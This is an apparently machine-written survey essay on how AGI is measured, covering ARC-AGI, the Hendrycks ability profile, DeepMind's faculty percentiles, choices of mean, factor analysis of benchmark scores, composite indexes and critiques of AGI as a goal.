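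The foundation's caution is consistent with the test's design. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and nothing in them changes while the player is thinking. Someone who can learn any of them in 20 minutes may still be unable to run a school or settle an argument between neighbours. But the foundation had defined "beating" the benchmark as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen, and Astra did this on the 55 semi-private games with its usual memory features. A critic could reasonably question the purpose of the test if passing it isn't evidence of general intelligence.

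Critics of the series say that each version becomes one more narrow task. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 support this view, since models that had mastered their coloured grids did badly at the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 supports it less clearly, because the hidden games had different mechanics from the public ones and Astra was not built only to play them. But outsiders can't tell how much Astra had trained on similar games, and a company could invent thousands of them even though the foundation hides its own.

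### Should the test keep changing?

Chollet and colleagues reply that a benchmark for general intelligence has to keep adapting. A task measures the ability to handle novelty only while the task is new, so any fixed set of tasks eventually stops measuring it. They propose to keep building tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when making such tests "becomes simply impossible".

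This fits his definition well. It would also explain why a score can be real evidence in its first year and poor evidence later, even if no one cheated. But it changes his advice from 2019, when he wanted an objective function that would show the way to a clear target. A test that its designers replace whenever systems do well on it doesn't give researchers one fixed quantity to raise, and a score of 30% on one version can't be compared with 30% on the next.

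Task selection is another problem. If designers look for tasks that current models fail, every version will start with a low score, however general the models have become. Narayanan made the same objection to Moravec's paradox. People also fail at some tasks that are easy for machines, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

How long each version lasted is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Systems may be getting better at unfamiliar tasks, as Chollet's standard would suggest. But companies also had more money and more reason to prepare for each new version, and that alone could explain why each lasted less time than the one before.

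A first score on a new format would distinguish between these explanations better, if the designers chose the tasks before trying them on any AI system and tested only models released before outsiders had seen the format. Chollet sketched a similar test in 2019, in which an independent referee would take a game that a system had mastered, invent related games with different rules and measure how much practice the system needed to learn each one. He also proposed a "teacher" program that would keep inventing tasks, drawing on the real world so that developers could not predict them all.

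In September 2026, ARC Prize was considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations, but it has not yet said which approach it will take. Both abilities would be harder to score than a game, in which people can count the moves a player needs to finish a level. For example, there is no agreed unit for how inventive an idea is.

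## Human ability profiles and combined indexes: scoring general intelligence by parts

ARC-AGI focuses on how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and its designers have to keep inventing new ones. Psychologists instead measure human intelligence by testing many separate abilities, such as memory, vocabulary and mental rotation, and combining the results. AI researchers have adapted this approach in two ways. Some start from a list of human abilities and check which of them a model has. Others combine scores from existing benchmarks into a single number.

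### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering a story, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow it.

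Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
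| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
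| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but three rows did not change. Neither model could store new information from one day to the next. Both could produce ideas quickly from what they had learned in training, but they got no credit for accuracy because they often invented facts. Both read and wrote fast, but they were slow at speed tests with pictures and sound or could not do them.

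Developers can work around such weaknesses. A model that can't remember last week's conversation can reread a transcript of it before every answer, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. But people with poor memories keep diaries, and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute showed how much a model can gain from good notes. Test results can't settle whether notes count as memory, because that is a decision about the definition.

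The definition describes tasks and lets anyone score a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. It is therefore harder to train for than a fixed benchmark, but two people may score the same system differently. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table may not reflect the abilities of models in late 2026 well.

### Comparing models with a sample of people

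In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed its own list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), using human abilities as the reference point. One of the researchers, Shane Legg, had tried to define intelligence without reference to people in his 2007 formula. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, leave out parts of human thinking and lack good comparisons with human performance.

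Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The list differs considerably from Hendrycks's. General knowledge, a tenth of his total, is only one part of memory here. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but they want researchers to measure it as well.

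They propose three steps:

1. Researchers test a system on several private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Researchers report, for each faculty, the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. If it beats 300 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, it is at the 30th percentile for memory.

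The proposal has no total score, so it doesn't have to weight the faculties. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties counts as having a significant weakness, however well it does in the others. Nobody can yet carry out the whole procedure. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, the company opened a contest on Kaggle, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced together with the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

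Tools make such tests hard to interpret. If a model can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches and may not measure its memory at all. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system with its built-in tools, since customers use it that way, and would give the human sample the same tools. They concede that the harness then affects how intelligent a model appears.

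### What an average hides

A system could score 90% overall, which sounds close to AGI, with full marks in nine of the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues measure and a zero in the tenth. They warn that if the zero is for memory storage, the system has a form of amnesia that severely limits it. They recommend publishing the whole ability profile alongside the total.

The total is high because it is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number, n. The geometric mean is the nth root of the scores' product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The table shows all three means when nine abilities are at 100% and the tenth varies.

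| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability everywhere, so strength in one area should not make up for failure in another. He uses a formula that includes all three means:

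M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more a weak ability counts. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point higher than in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

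These figures depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth of full marks would have given 39%. GPT-5 fails the memory tests in either case, so the difference comes entirely from an arbitrary constant.

Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. But the similarity means little, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores are not measured in the same unit.

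The choice of mean also affects what developers have reason to improve. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while its geometric mean, by Fourati's method, would rise from 16% to about 55%. A company seeking a higher score would therefore work on memory if the index used the geometric mean, but on whatever was easiest to improve if it used the arithmetic mean.

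Neither rule is right for every purpose. Someone who wants a letter translated doesn't need the system to remember it tomorrow, but a company that wants an assistant to learn its business over a year can't use one that forgets everything. All the rules give the same score to a system with full marks in everything, but they give different answers for how far other systems are from that point, which is what people usually want to learn from a progress score.

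In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated capability from generality, which every such average mixes together. They arranged tasks by difficulty and measured how often an agent succeeds at each level. Suppose there are ten levels. One agent solves every task up to level five and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have the same capability because they solve the same share overall, but the first has much greater generality because it solves every task within its range. When the researchers applied the two measures to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that capability and generality don't always go together, and that a very specialised agent can still have high capability.

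By this account, a model that proves theorems but gets children's questions wrong has high capability and low generality. This result depends on how difficulty is defined. Today's models look specialised if "difficult" means difficult for people, but they might look quite general on a scale based on how often a topic appears in training text.

### Factor analysis of model scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, accounts for much of this. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models. In a simplified form, its equation is

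score of model i on test j = λ_j × g_i + e_ij

Here g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on it, and e_ij covers everything else. Factor analysis finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component captures

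(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, typical of human mental tests, this is about 50%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 82%.

Language models are closer to the second figure. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. The methods differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

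The factor is not quite universal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and others in which the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56. That study found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflicting results as a sign that researchers have not met the preconditions for such an analysis, including a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

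### One ability, or progress at everything?

Like psychologists, Ilić and Gignac use "general intelligence" to mean the pattern of correlations, regardless of the level of ability. Researchers have found such a pattern in dogs and deer, so finding it in language models can't show that the models are close to human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general ability", partly because the models may be displaying learned expertise.

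Krakauer separates the statistical fact of a common factor from its possible causes. The factor might come from one underlying capacity, or from many overlapping skills that happen to improve together. Models' skills have an obvious reason to improve together, because developers try to make each model better than the last. Suppose two old models score 10 and 12 on one benchmark, and 12 and 10 on another. Two new models score 90 and 92 on the first, and 92 and 90 on the second. Within each generation, the model that does better on one benchmark does worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is +0.999. A psychologist who tested five-year-olds and adults together would find a large general factor for much the same reason.

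Krakauer divided the models by release date and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group included models trained to reason at length, which were especially good at mathematics. We would expect such a drop if separate skills had begun to improve at different rates. But the 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer does not claim to have confirmed the change statistically.

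Model size is another common cause. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, although the benefit diminished as models grew. A larger network might have more of some single capacity or just room for more separate skills, and the correlation would look the same either way.

A factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with other tests or affect the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, the most serious gap in Hendrycks's profile, and a factor analysis of the two would miss it. The same happens when every model gets nearly full marks.

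### Epoch AI's index and what remains

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the common factor to measure models, combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. Old and new models have rarely been run on the same benchmarks, so Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that have been run on several. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. This resembles Elo ratings in chess, with benchmarks in place of some of the players. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of about 130.

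Correlations between benchmarks give some support for using one scale. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming. But Epoch warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variance in benchmark scores that remains after the first component, which captured about half. The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but comparatively poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's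 Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch uses this result to compare two explanations of the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

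Companies' spending on industry-specific training data is better evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if every ability improved together. Even that is inconclusive, since the data could also help with other tasks. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for and seeing whether the results follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have prepared for.

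For now, the common factor justifies ranking models by one number on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. It does not show that the number measures a single ability, much less one that would extend to untested tasks.

### A private index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes another combined score and released a new version on 28 October 2026. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 60% of the index's weight now comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers. The share of questions that are private may differ, because the tests carry unequal weights. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, has only 132 tasks but counts for 15% of the total.

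The change widened the gap between the leading model and the best open one, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download, from 3 points under the previous version to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 46. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights but had not yet done so. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, behind even Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

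IT之家 concludes that developers had inflated their scores by optimising for public questions. That may be true, but Artificial Analysis gave more weight to practical work by agents at the same time, and FrontierCode scores code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Open models may be worse at such work regardless of contamination. To separate the two causes, someone would have to replace public questions with private ones of the same kind, as researchers did with ImageNet's photographs.

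The total also hides differences between tests. No model led on all nine, and Kimi, 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall, came first on one with 67%. The setting that controls how long a model works makes an even larger difference. Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, almost twice its lead over Kimi, while the cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04 a task.

### Why have a general target?

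A list of abilities can draw attention to the ones companies neglect. GPT-5 improved almost everywhere on ordinary benchmarks, but Hendrycks's profile showed that it had made no progress on storing memories. DeepMind's list showed that hardly anyone had good tests of attention or metacognition, and the company then offered prizes for some. A profile can do this without a total score and without anyone adopting general intelligence as a goal, but researchers still need some idea of the whole to notice that a part is missing.

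Forecasters need to agree on what they are predicting. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that people revise the criteria for "AGI" whenever machines meet them. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining it as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. With a written list of tasks, forecasters can at least check later whether a forecast was right. Forecasts of intermediate scores are less useful, since GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on which type of mean is used to combine its scores.

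Governments and companies could also use a shared definition to check public claims. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies one to a strong claim that AI has reached the level of a well-educated adult. The claim fails under Hendrycks's definition for the systems he tested, because they would have to match such an adult across the whole profile. The paper praises the definition for precisely identifying the people it refers to, but finds it unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

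For safety policy, however, a general score can be the wrong measure. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could attack power grids as categories separate from AGI, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. A law that applied only to systems scoring above 90% could miss one that scored 60% overall but was exceptionally skilled in virology. Officials could still use the score to track how broadly AI can replace human thinking, as long as they test for dangerous abilities separately.

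### Contested goals and the museum of everything

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the goal of AGI itself in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that people use the term for very different things, so they can seem to agree about pursuing AGI while disagreeing about what is worth building. Choosing which abilities matter also involves values, and technical language can make the choice look neutral. They want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue several, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

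Defenders of a definition can answer that writing one down makes the disagreement visible. Readers can see that Hendrycks gives speed as much weight as reasoning, and can recalculate the total with different weights. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. This defense addresses the complaint about hidden values better than the one about premature agreement. A single percentage from a paper with more than 30 authors will be repeated far more often than the discussion of its weights, and few people who repeat "57%" will know that the test leaves out physical skills or that its examples are all in English.

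Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues doubt that a general benchmark can be valid at all. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything. He walks through rooms of oddly grouped objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet are like the museum. Each is a limited collection that particular people assembled for particular reasons, so a high score on it can't establish general ability. They recommend tests with a stated and limited purpose.

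Hendrycks would reply that his definition specifies tasks, not datasets, and is based on a tested theory of human abilities instead of whatever data was at hand. This makes the collection less arbitrary but leaves a different gap. The theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, comes from studying differences between people. An ability that nearly everyone has, such as knowing that you must take the car to the car wash, hardly varies between people, so factor analysis of human scores would tend to miss it, just as an analysis of models misses abilities they all lack. Hendrycks adds tests of common sense, which help but make up only 2% of the total. Burnell and colleagues call their own list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it.

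### Would bounded systems be enough?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single general system. He describes a future in which AI provides a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing a chip or checking another service's design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could take on any task, as a general intelligence could. He considers this safer than building one agent with broad, long-term goals, because people could limit the information each service has and the actions it can take, and use some services to check others.

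One reply is that general-purpose systems have been beating specialised ones. Epoch notes that models trained to predict text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another, and customers like having one assistant for everything. Dividing work among bounded services also takes effort, because somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. But in protein folding, the specialised AlphaFold 3 still did far better in 2026 than general-purpose agents on targets without a template.

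Drexler's objection also applies more to independent agents than to breadth. Hendrycks's tests measure what a system can do when asked, and none of them rewards a system for having its own goals. A system could score 100% and still work only on tasks that people give it, with limited time and access. Long-term memory is a harder case. Improving it would raise GPT-5's score most under Fourati's rule, but it would also let a system carry information from one task to the next, which a bounded service can rule out.

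How much people would lose by following Drexler depends on which of Epoch's two scenarios is true. If each ability has to be developed separately, a collection of specialist systems loses little compared with a general system, and it can leave out abilities that seem dangerous. If one underlying ability improves everything, specialist systems will keep falling behind general ones, and companies that restrict themselves to bounded services will be at a disadvantage. The evidence from benchmark scores is too weak to decide between them.
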